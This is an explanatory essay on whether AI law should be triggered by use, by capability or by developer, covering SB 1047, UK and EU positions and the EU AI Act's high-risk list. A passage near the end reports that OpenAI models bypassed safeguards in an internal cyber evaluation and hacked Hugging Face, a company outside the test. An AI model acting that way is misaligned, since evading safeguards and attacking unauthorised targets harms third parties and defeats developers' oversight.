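# Regulating AI by Use or by Capability, and Whether a Treaty Could Control Uses Alone

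## What a rule on AI can attach to, and why general-purpose models make the choice hard

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, technical standards and international agreements that govern how organisations build, sell and use AI. Each rule needs some fact that triggers it. A law might apply because an employer uses software to choose whom to hire, because a piece of software can break into computers, or because the software's developer spends billions of dollars a year on AI research. Policymakers and scholars have proposed rules of all three sorts. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, combines two of them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide by the parliament's research service, summarises the law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

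Diplomats writing a treaty on AI would face the same choice. They would also have trouble using a list of items, as treaties on dangerous goods usually do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, reports that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life, and something so widely used is awkward to put on such a list.

### Models, systems and general-purpose models

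An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. Current models consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and an architecture, which specifies how inputs are run through them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly producing an output, measuring the error, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it.

An AI system is a model together with the software, tools and interface through which someone uses it. The line between the two is not always clear. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 legal, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" or related terms and 43 of "AI model". They propose that a part belongs to the model if the system needs it to produce outputs, if training changes it, and if it normally stays fixed afterwards. A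 chatbot's weights meet all three conditions. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation, can change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal, but it contains no trained parameters and so belongs to the system. A database in which the chatbot looks things up also belongs to the system.

Courts and regulators have already had to work with the line between a model and the system built around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components around the model had elicited the output. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model, GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the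 data may have stayed in the model, since the remedy changed only the system.

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, don't need their own category. The European Commission's guidance on the Act classes an agent as a system, typically with a general-purpose model inside, because an agent usually has some form of interface.

A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. Earlier models mostly had one evident job. *Effective AI Regulation Requires Understanding General-Purpose AI* (2024), from Brookings, a Washington research institute, gives the example of a lending model, which predicts repayment from a fixed set of facts about a borrower. Nobody would ask it for medical advice or a ranking of the local coffee shops, but a general-purpose model will attempt all of these on request. *Why Public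 Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, argues that this affects oversight. The makers of a narrow tool had to mark out the task, assemble the data and define measurable behaviour, and an inspector could in principle examine each of those. A police force can start using a general-purpose model without doing that work.

### From training to end use

A developer first trains a model by fitting its weights to enormous quantities of text, images or other data, then refines it in a step called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing follows, though in practice it overlaps with training, and staff measure what the model can do and how it behaves. The model's abilities can still change after that. According to the same report, recent gains have come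 increasingly from post-training and from using more computation while the model produces an answer, so the same weights can perform better or worse depending on how someone runs them.

The developer may then use the model inside the company, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, imagine a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. They also discuss models that help create newer models or monitor the company's cybersecurity.

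The two main ways to release a model are to sell access while keeping the weights on the developer's own servers, or to publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter (open weights). Other firms then build the model into products, such as a legal drafting tool or a recruitment service. The last stage is end use, when a bank, a hospital or a private person uses one of those products.

Deployment means putting a system to work for users or customers outside the team that built it. Usage varies. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan write of "internal deployments" where others would write of internal use. The EU AI Act's 68 definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include "deployer" (a body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use) but neither "deployment" nor "internal use". The nearest terms are "placing on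 the market", the first supply of a system or model on the EU market, and "putting into service", which covers supplying a system for first use by a deployer or for one's own use in the EU. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Act can therefore cover a company's own use of a system, but it does not cover a model still in the laboratory.

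### Triggers and duties

A rule has a trigger, which is the fact that makes it apply, and a duty, which is what it then requires and of whom. Debates about AI law often fail to distinguish the two.

Two American bills that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss show the difference. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models based on their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The bill set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added that the computation must have cost at least $100 million. It would have required a safety plan and reasonable care against critical harms, meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have applied wherever an AI system made decisions with a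 material effect on someone's access to work or to services such as banking and healthcare. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from businesses using AI as well as those making it.

Three kinds of trigger recur throughout the debate:

- A use-based rule applies because of the purpose or setting in which someone uses an AI system.
- A capability-based rule applies because of what a model can do, or because of a stand-in for that such as training compute.
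- A developer-based rule, which some writers call entity-based, applies because of features of the company, such as its spending on AI research.

Ordinary objects can be subject to several kinds of rule at once. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of knives. Some rules depend on the knife's form, such as the restrictions many governments place on switchblades. Others depend on the setting, such as airport rules that keep knives of virtually every form out of the passenger cabin.

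What triggers a rule does not determine the duties it imposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a developer-based trigger, which would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year or plans to in the current one, and they deliberately leave open how heavy the duties should be. They also describe a mixed design in which a model's properties trigger the rule but the duties cover the whole company, including matters unrelated to any one model, such as protecting secret algorithms from theft.

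Triggers also differ in how early they can apply. A company's budget can be known before training begins. Developers can also roughly estimate training compute in advance, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes. That report, which the state's governor commissioned, also considers thresholds based on the results of risk evaluations, which require a model to test, and on observed impact, which can be measured only once the model has users. A use-based trigger can apply before anyone has used a system. The EU's, for example, depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

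### Schedules and the general-purpose problem

A schedule is an annex to a treaty that lists controlled items, usually in tiers with different duties. The top tier might carry a near-total ban and the lowest a requirement to report large quantities, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. At least initially, the item itself triggers the duties, so a laboratory that holds a listed substance comes under the treaty's controls without anyone first having to show how the laboratory intends to use it.

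An entry on a schedule of controlled items can single out dangerous holders only if they hold something that lawful holders do not. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to keep a nerve agent, so naming one burdens almost no lawful holders. But an entry for "any AI model able to find exploitable flaws in software" would control a bank's security staff along with a thief who wants to rob the bank, and omitting it would control neither. Most AI capabilities raise this general-purpose problem, because their dangerous and lawful holders have the same models.

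Cyber capabilities are the clearest example of why general-purpose models make it hard to choose between regulating uses and regulating capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems able to write working code also help create malware. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, highlights the report's point that it is hard to restrict harmful cyber uses without slowing defensive work, such as building agents that find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

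General-purpose models make the problem worse because each one has many capabilities. A list entry that names one capability therefore covers a model that people also use for email, recipes and homework. Coglianese and Crum compare such a model to a Swiss army knife and cite a study that sorted uses of large language models into at least a hundred categories. They think it is impossible to specify every use in advance, which is as much a problem for a list of uses as for a list of capabilities.

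The problem is smaller when a capability has fewer lawful holders. Whether any AI capability has few lawful holders, and whether anyone could test for such a capability reliably, are empirical questions.

### One model, four uses

Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year on AI research and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A retailer uses the model to rank job applicants, and its security team uses it to check the company's own network for weaknesses. A stranger with an ordinary account could use it to attack someone else's network. The developer has it do AI research by writing code and running experiments for the next model. Which of these four uses a rule covers depends heavily on what triggers the rule.

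| What the model does | Use-based rule | Capability-based rule | Developer-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants (hiring) | Applies if the rule names recruitment | Applies to the model | Applies to the developer, not the retailer |
| Checks the retailer's own network (defence) | Applies only if the rule names network security | Applies to the model | Applies to the developer, not the retailer |
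| Attacks someone else's network (attack) | Applies only if the rule names such attacks | Applies to the model | Applies to the developer, not the attacker |
| Does research for its developer (research) | Applies only if the rule names AI research | Applies to the model, if the rule starts before release | Applies to the developer, with or without a release |

The EU's list of high-risk uses covers hiring. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, summarises draft Commission guidelines of 2026 under which the list includes systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. The retailer doesn't need a special product for this because, as Brookings noted, an employer can instruct a general-purpose model to screen applicants. Using AI to scan the retailer's own servers for defence resembles another item on the list, safety components of critical infrastructure, but probably falls outside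 it. The draft guidelines separate safety components from cybersecurity components, and the test is whether a system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity.

A model can receive identical requests from a defender and an attacker. Both supply a network address and ask for a way in, and the difference is who owns the network. No provider will list breaking into other people's networks as its product's intended purpose, so a rule triggered by the provider's own documents does not cover the attack. Computer-crime law still prohibits the break-in, regardless of the tool used.

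A capability-based rule treats all four uses the same, because it applies to the model. Third Way, a Washington think tank, reports that laws most often identify the most advanced models by training compute and that the EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. The example model is twenty times over that threshold. The duties then fall mainly on the developer, whoever the user is. Only the research use depends on whether the rule applies from the start of training or only once the model reaches the market.

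The developer spends $3 billion a year, so it is also well past the $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording. The retailer and the intruder are not AI developers, so such a rule affects them only through what it requires of the developer, such as checking who its customers are. It affects the research use directly, because the developer and the user are the same company.

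## The case for regulating uses

People who favour use-based rules mostly start from the claim that the danger of an AI model depends on what someone does with it, and where. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay for their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Other writers have added arguments from legal history, the ease of copying software, and competition between firms.

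### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. They found in small tests that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email is ordinary, and might just mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the criminal never shows to the model. A model could be made to refuse phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all, which would also stop marketers from using it to write theirs.

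They find the same pattern in biology. Someone trying to make a pathogen has to obtain materials, keep cells alive in a laboratory and spread the result, and most of the questions involved are about general synthetic biology. To be certain of never helping such a person, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A student's homework question raises a milder form of the problem, because the model lacks the information to identify it as homework.

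Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Some content, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and models should refuse to make it. The two originally listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. Many developers make their models refuse all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that worthwhile, because blocking lawful nude images matters less than blocking emails would. So a control on the model can make sense even when the model lacks the context to separate harmful requests from lawful ones, provided that refusing everyone blocks little of value.

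They conclude from this that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already catch phishing, whoever wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history, which is far easier than judging each request on its own. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

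Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The phishing example shows that a model is badly placed to sort good requests from bad ones, but it doesn't show what should trigger a legal duty. A law could apply to a model because of its capabilities and then require its host to monitor accounts, the measure that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

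Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement of the risks is also out of date. In 2024 they thought open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, one part of cybersecurity. By mid-2026 Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* described Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as "extraordinarily good hackers" and put China's top models, most of them open-weight, only months behind America's. Narayanan and Kapoor did propose that testers mount attacks with models to learn early what adversaries could do, so that defenders could prepare. But they wanted these capability tests to warn defenders, not to trigger duties on developers.

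Kevin Riggle goes further than they do, arguing in *Regulate Systems, Not Models*, a guest column on a law site at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that models have no capabilities at all. A model is a file on a disk, and it can do something only when a program loads it and connects it to the world. This is true, but the file is the expensive part to produce, and the program can be short. Howard, discussed below, notes that the code for running Meta's Llama 3 is under 300 lines. A regulator who wants to know what systems people could build next year will still look at the file.

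### Conduct and tools

The legal argument is that governments punish harmful conduct and leave the tools alone. A person who attacks someone with a hammer is liable, but there is no separate legal regime for making hammers. Perault (2025) makes this argument in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital investor that campaigns for what it calls "Little Tech" and so has a financial interest in how AI is regulated. He points out that the law punishes people who commit crimes with computers, though no single law governs how companies build them. Lawmakers also put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, and held users and businesses responsible for what they did with them.

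Perault wants governments to enforce the laws they already have on fraud, civil rights, deceptive trade and competition, none of which makes an exception for AI. He accepts that this may take money, for example to train prosecutors and help agencies share information. An article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Congress passed it before algorithms were common in healthcare, but it still governs how AI tools handle patients' data because it protects the data whatever software is used.

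The history is selective, though. Governments do regulate some tools in advance, including the switchblades that Coglianese and Crum mention, and they require medicines to pass trials before they are sold. Perault has shown only that lawmakers usually leave general-purpose tools alone when most of their uses are harmless and the worst ones are limited in scale. Someone who thinks a very capable model could help kill thousands of people will not accept the hammer as a fair comparison. The disagreement is then about how dangerous the models are, which legal history can't settle.

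### Copying, publication and the size of firms

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the laboratory Answer.AI, argues that rules on models would fail in practice and do damage in the attempt. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper that proposed standards, and possibly licences, for developing the most advanced models. Howard writes that weights are only numbers, so anyone who gets hold of them can copy them almost for free, and that people who want them badly enough will use bribery, blackmail or theft. Others could train their own models, either by spending about $100 million or by pooling home computers, since the chips that train models are also used for playing games. Stopping all of this would require surveillance of private machines.

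The argument about copying has held up better than the one about home computers. Leading systems now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and it is not obvious that a network of volunteers could compete. But a licensing rule in one country does little about weights that a company in another country has already published, which is why Mint calls a permanent American block on the strongest models unworkable. This is less of a problem for rules that several countries share, and for weights that nobody has released yet.

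The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a more recent version of the argument in February 2026 under the title *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. The essay makes the point about copying and adds that the American constitutional protection of free speech may cover publishing a model, so a licensing law might not survive in court. Howard cites a supporting precedent from 1997, when the Supreme Court struck down parts of a law restricting speech on the internet because they were too broad and vague. But that case concerned words and pictures meant for people, and a court could well decide that a file of model weights is different. The speech argument is a real legal risk for American legislators, but it gives other countries no reason to prefer regulating uses to regulating capabilities.

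The argument about competition is that only large firms can afford to be liable for everything a general tool might do. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a submission on California's Senate Bill 1047, Howard (2024) compared a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose makers can't guarantee that nobody will misuse them. If the law makes developers liable for misuse anyway, he wrote, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" will make such tools. He asked the legislature to regulate uses in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure instead.

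Companies' positions on the bill only partly matched this argument. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. This doesn't refute Howard, because large firms may oppose a rule that costs them money even if it hurts their smaller rivals more. But a condition added later, that training must have cost at least $100 million, would have exempted most startups. Howard's complaint is stronger when applied to small firms and researchers who build on models that others publish. On his account, if a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, and anyone can alter the model afterwards, nobody can lawfully publish the best models.

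### Capability controls inside use-based plans

The *IEEE Spectrum* essay proposes a scheme for putting use-based regulation into law. It sorts uses of AI into tiers of risk and sets out where the authorities would enforce the rules. In the top tier, "hazardous dual-use functions" would be confined to licensed facilities.

That last rule is a capability control. A "dual-use" function has both lawful and harmful purposes, so the purpose can't be what brings a system into the tier. A system falls into the tier because of what it can do, and it must stay inside a licensed facility whatever the holder intends. Somebody would have to decide which functions are hazardous and test systems for them, and critics of capability-based rules say regulators can't do those tasks well. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the essay's claim about copying. If model files spread too easily for licences to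 control them, licensing a facility can't confine a function that people can get by downloading a file.

Howard's proposed fix for SB 1047 is somewhat similar. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) distinguished releasing a model, which means handing over its weights and code, from deploying a system that uses it. He wanted the law to cover only deployment, including deployment inside the company, since he saw no safety reason to treat internal and external deployment differently. But he kept the bill's threshold for training compute and would have applied it to the combined total for all the models in a system. His version of the law would therefore depend on both a setting (deployment) and a proxy for capability (compute). He also admitted that someone could always strip the safeguards out of a published system, because a law of this kind "can only define legal and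 illegal behaviors".

This suggests that supporters of regulating uses find it hard to do without a capability test once the possible harm is large enough, though it does not show that they are wrong about ordinary risks.

### Governments that took this view

The United Kingdom adopted the idea as general policy. Its white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed that existing regulators apply five shared principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, to AI within their own fields, rather than attaching rules to the technology itself. The government called this approach context-based. For example, it said a chatbot that sorts customer requests for a clothes shop shouldn't face the same rules as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients.

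In its February 2024 response to the public consultation, the government acknowledged that some risks from highly capable general-purpose systems could go without effective safeguards, because these systems have so many uses that they don't fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. It expected that binding requirements on the developers of such systems would eventually be necessary, but kept the context-based approach for everything else.

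On 18 November 2023, about two and a half weeks before a decisive meeting on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on how to regulate AI. Its main claim was that the danger comes from how people apply AI systems and not from the technology, according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report published by Inquirer. The three governments wanted the Act to regulate applications and to leave foundation models, an older name for general-purpose models, to codes of conduct. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, gave an economic reason, saying that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide".

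Even this paper would have put some obligations on model developers. They would have had to publish model cards, which describe a model's workings, capabilities and limits. The paper called this "mandatory self-regulation" and opposed sanctions at the start. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that penalties could have followed only after repeated breaches, and that the European Parliament wanted binding rules on foundation models in the Act itself. The Parliament largely got its way, since the final Act has duties for general-purpose models alongside its list of high-risk uses.

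Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047 is probably the best-known official statement of the case for regulating uses. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in high-risk environments, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it would have applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. He also said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

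The rest of the letter makes less of a case for regulating uses than this suggests. Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security. A supporter of capability-based rules could agree with this objection to using compute as a measure of danger. Newsom asked for rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, which rules out relying only on punishment after the event.

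### The view in late 2026

American commentators who favour free markets still argue for regulating uses, now against stronger proposals than SB 1047. *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) responds to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a federal ban on AI that surpasses the most intelligent humans, and to a similar proposal by a British MP. Raus argues that if an AI system commits fraud or hacks a network, governments should enforce existing laws and fill gaps with narrow new ones. He adds that China would be unlikely to follow a ban on superintelligence.

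James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for targeted rules on AI models in government systems, on sensitive data and on what major American platforms distribute. According to the excerpt in Instapundit's *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, treating AI companies in this more "normal" way makes sense if you think super-advanced AI isn't on the horizon. He cites a survey in which five out of six AI technologists forecast that it isn't. Much of the dispute depends on that forecast, and people who reject it have little reason to accept the policy.

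In *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (Homeland Security Newswire), a legal scholar makes a related proposal that lawmakers first name the interests AI can threaten, such as privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and then create duties around each one for systems, organisations and people. The scholar shares the use-based camp's focus on effects but not its confidence in existing law, and thinks that separate rules for particular technologies have left a patchwork.

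In practice, the US government has moved towards controlling models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart see this as another case of the government stretching laws written for other purposes. Their complaint also applies to Perault and Raus, who would rely on such laws too, though to punish conduct rather than to hold back models.

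### Uses that nobody foresaw

Critics of use-based rules repeat Coglianese and Crum's point about lists, that nobody can specify every use of a general-purpose model in advance. A speaker at a Canadian parliamentary hearing, transcribed on openparliament.ca, said that for the more extreme risks, regulating a tool like ChatGPT use by use would be a "losing game of whac-a-mole".

Supporters can reply that laws on conduct need no such list. Fraud is illegal whether the fraudster uses a letter or a chatbot, and HIPAA covered AI tools that its drafters had never seen. The objection has more force against a closed list of uses, which has to name a use before it can cover it. (A thesis discussed in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* is that use-only rules also tend to reach much further than they first appear to.)

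The other reply is that testing models in advance has the same problem. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that certifying an AI system before release would mean anticipating every tool it might use and every context it might work in, including tools that don't yet exist. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead, modeled on the rules for driving, medicine and critical infrastructure. This is a good argument against certifying a system as safe for all purposes, but a weaker one against narrower tests. An evaluator can test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software without predicting who will ask it to.

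### Harms that leave nobody to sue or punish

Liability and criminal law deter people by making them expect to be sued or punished for the harm they do. In January 2026 Google and Character.ai, which makes a role-playing chatbot, agreed to settle a wrongful-death lawsuit brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the chatbot heavily before he died by suicide. That case had a family to sue, an identifiable company and a working court. After an attack with mass casualties, there might be none of these. The attacker may be dead, in hiding or unable to pay for even a tiny part of the damage, and someone willing to die is hard to deter.

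Howard's answer in 2023 was to protect the places where harm would happen. Governments could secure chemical laboratories and the machines that print DNA, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and require safety checks before some of those connections. He thought AI could help find the weak points, since a system must be able to identify a weakness to exploit it. He conceded that securing every DNA printer would be a big job, but thought it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. With such measures, a use-based regime could act before anyone is harmed.

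Defenders must still fix the weaknesses they find, however, and an attacker with the same model needs only one that they haven't fixed. The cost of defence also falls on people who never chose to release the model. Narayanan and Kapoor write that defences outside the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They think developers have a moral responsibility to bear part of this cost, but that the law has no way to make them, and that nobody yet understands well how to assign liability for misuse.

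In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed their developers' safeguards during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Raus takes the attack as a reason to give businesses the best defensive tools and to apply the laws on hacking. But Perault's comparison of AI to a hammer assumes that a person is using the tool, and here the models themselves selected the target, a company that was not part of the test. A court might hold OpenAI responsible for running the evaluation carelessly, but that would be a rule about how a developer handles a powerful model internally, which is different from punishing a user for misusing a tool.

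## How the EU's list of high-risk uses works

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI systems through a closed list of uses, so it is a good case for studying how well such a list works for general-purpose models. The list is in Annex III, and Article 6 sets the test for which systems fall under it. The official guide to that test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The draft is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, a compliance software firm, expects the market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act nationally, to use it as their starting point. A company that classifies its system differently will need a file explaining why.

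The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and scheduled the final version for the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. It could still reword any of the passages discussed below.

### From the provider's documents to a classification

Classification starts with whether the product is an AI system. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A recruitment program that only applies rules a person wrote, such as rejecting any form without a phone number, should fall outside this definition.

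The next step is to identify the intended purpose, which Article 3(12) ties to the provider's own documents. Article 3(13) separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which lies outside the intended purpose. The provider has to classify the system before selling it. Having a person check every recommendation makes no difference at this stage, because it doesn't change what the system is for, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

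A system can then be high-risk by two routes. The product route, under Article 6(1) and Annex I, covers AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. Software that decides whether a lift's doors can open safely would probably qualify, while software that shortens the wait for the lift would not.

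The EU narrowed this route in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Features that only add convenience or improve performance no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger people. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the main regime and into its own safety law, which must include matching requirements for AI by August 2028.

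The other route, under Article 6(2), is the list in Annex III. It has eight areas, and each area names particular uses.

| Area | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; sorting them by sensitive traits; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
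| Education and training | Admissions; marking; judging the right level of education for someone; detecting prohibited behaviour by students |
| Employment | Recruitment and selection; managing workers |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; personal credit scores; life and health insurance; emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Risk of becoming a victim; lie detectors; reliability of evidence; risk of offending; profiling in investigations |
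| Migration, asylum and borders | Lie detectors; risk assessments of travellers; visa, asylum and residence applications; identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges or resolving disputes outside court; influencing elections |

An AI system has to match one of the listed uses to be high-risk, and being used by a school or a police force isn't enough. The list has 25 uses if critical infrastructure counts as one. The European Commission describes the list as exhaustive and says this spares most systems in areas such as education and policing an unnecessary burden.

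The list classifies systems by purpose, so it can separate systems that are technically almost identical. It covers a border gate that checks a traveller's face against a criminal database, but not one that only compares the face with their passport photo. It covers software that scores a person's creditworthiness, but not software that scores a company from its balance sheet. An accounting firm can use AI to detect money laundering without the system counting as law enforcement, because the firm is meeting its own legal duty and not acting for the police. A rule triggered by the ability to match faces or predict defaults could not make these distinctions, which is probably the best argument for a list of uses.

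Someone still has to decide which uses each category covers. The Commission's draft chapter on Annex III is more than 140 pages long, and many of its examples depend on small details. For example, following a suspect by their gait involves biometric data, but following them by their red scarf does not.

### Four exemptions and who applies them

A provider whose system matches a listed use can still avoid the classification under Article 6(3), which the Commission calls a filter. Meeting any one of four conditions is enough:

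- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as by flagging contradictions in a completed assessment.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as anomalies in a teacher's marking, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
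- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the relevant legal provisions for an official who will decide a benefits claim.

The conditions for exemption share the idea that the system does not materially influence a decision about someone. The European Commission wants them read narrowly. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but not if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because the labels affect how an official sees the case. A provider that meets one condition is exempt from the high-risk rules even if some risk remains, with no further test of how dangerous the system is.

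A system that profiles people can never use the filter. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for hiring decisions that depart from a company's usual pattern. It would normally qualify for the exemption for detecting patterns, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters who conducted the interviews. Most software that scores or ranks people will be excluded for the same reason, so the filter mainly helps clerical tools.

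The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, where prospective customers can look it up. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the written assessment, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them. These checks depend on the authorities having enough staff, and late national preparations are one reason for the delay described below.

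### Changing the list

The Commission can add a use to Annex III by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can also remove uses or change the four exemptions, and Article 112 requires it to review the list every year.

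Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the list, which is much faster than passing a new law. Each new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission could add another use of AI in schools or courts, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation.

### The duties

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a guide for company executives, places the duties for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 27. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use training and test data that meet quality criteria, write technical documentation, keep logs, and give customers usable instructions. It must design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure. It must also have a quality management system, monitor the system's performance after the sale, and report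 serious incidents.

Before selling the system, the provider must assess whether it meets these requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside body for that assessment. Deployers have lighter duties, though some must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system.

These duties suit a product like recruitment software. Applicants are better protected from biased rankings if the provider has tested its data and a human recruiter can overrule the system. Classifying a system as high-risk does not ban it, and does not make a use lawful if another law prohibits that use.

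### A general-purpose chatbot

A company that makes recruitment software readily advertises its purpose, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot might not state one. If not stating a purpose kept a product off the list, companies could avoid the duties by marketing all their products as general assistants.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft covers a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose and classify the system as high-risk, particularly where its abilities make the uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

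Suppose a company sells a chatbot that can read and compare CVs, and a retailer wants to use it to rank job applicants. Whether the chatbot the company sells counts as high-risk depends on what the company has written about its intended use.

*The terms don't mention recruitment.* The company advertises the chatbot for any task at work. Ranking applicants is feasible and easy to foresee, so the chatbot is high-risk under paragraph 12. The exemptions don't apply, because ranking applicants is profiling. The chatbot company has a provider's duties, while the retailer has only a deployer's. The same reasoning applies to marking exams, scoring borrowers and assessing asylum claims, so the company would have to show that the chatbot is fit for all of these uses, even though most people use it for email.

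The company's terms exclude recruitment, but a marketing video on its website shows a manager asking the chatbot for the five best candidates. The chatbot is still high-risk, and the duties fall on the same parties as before.

If the company's terms, manuals, examples and advertising all rule out recruitment and the other listed uses, the chatbot is not high-risk when the company sells it. If the retailer builds a recruitment screening tool on top of it anyway, Article 25 makes the retailer the provider of a high-risk system, because the retailer has changed the chatbot's intended purpose.

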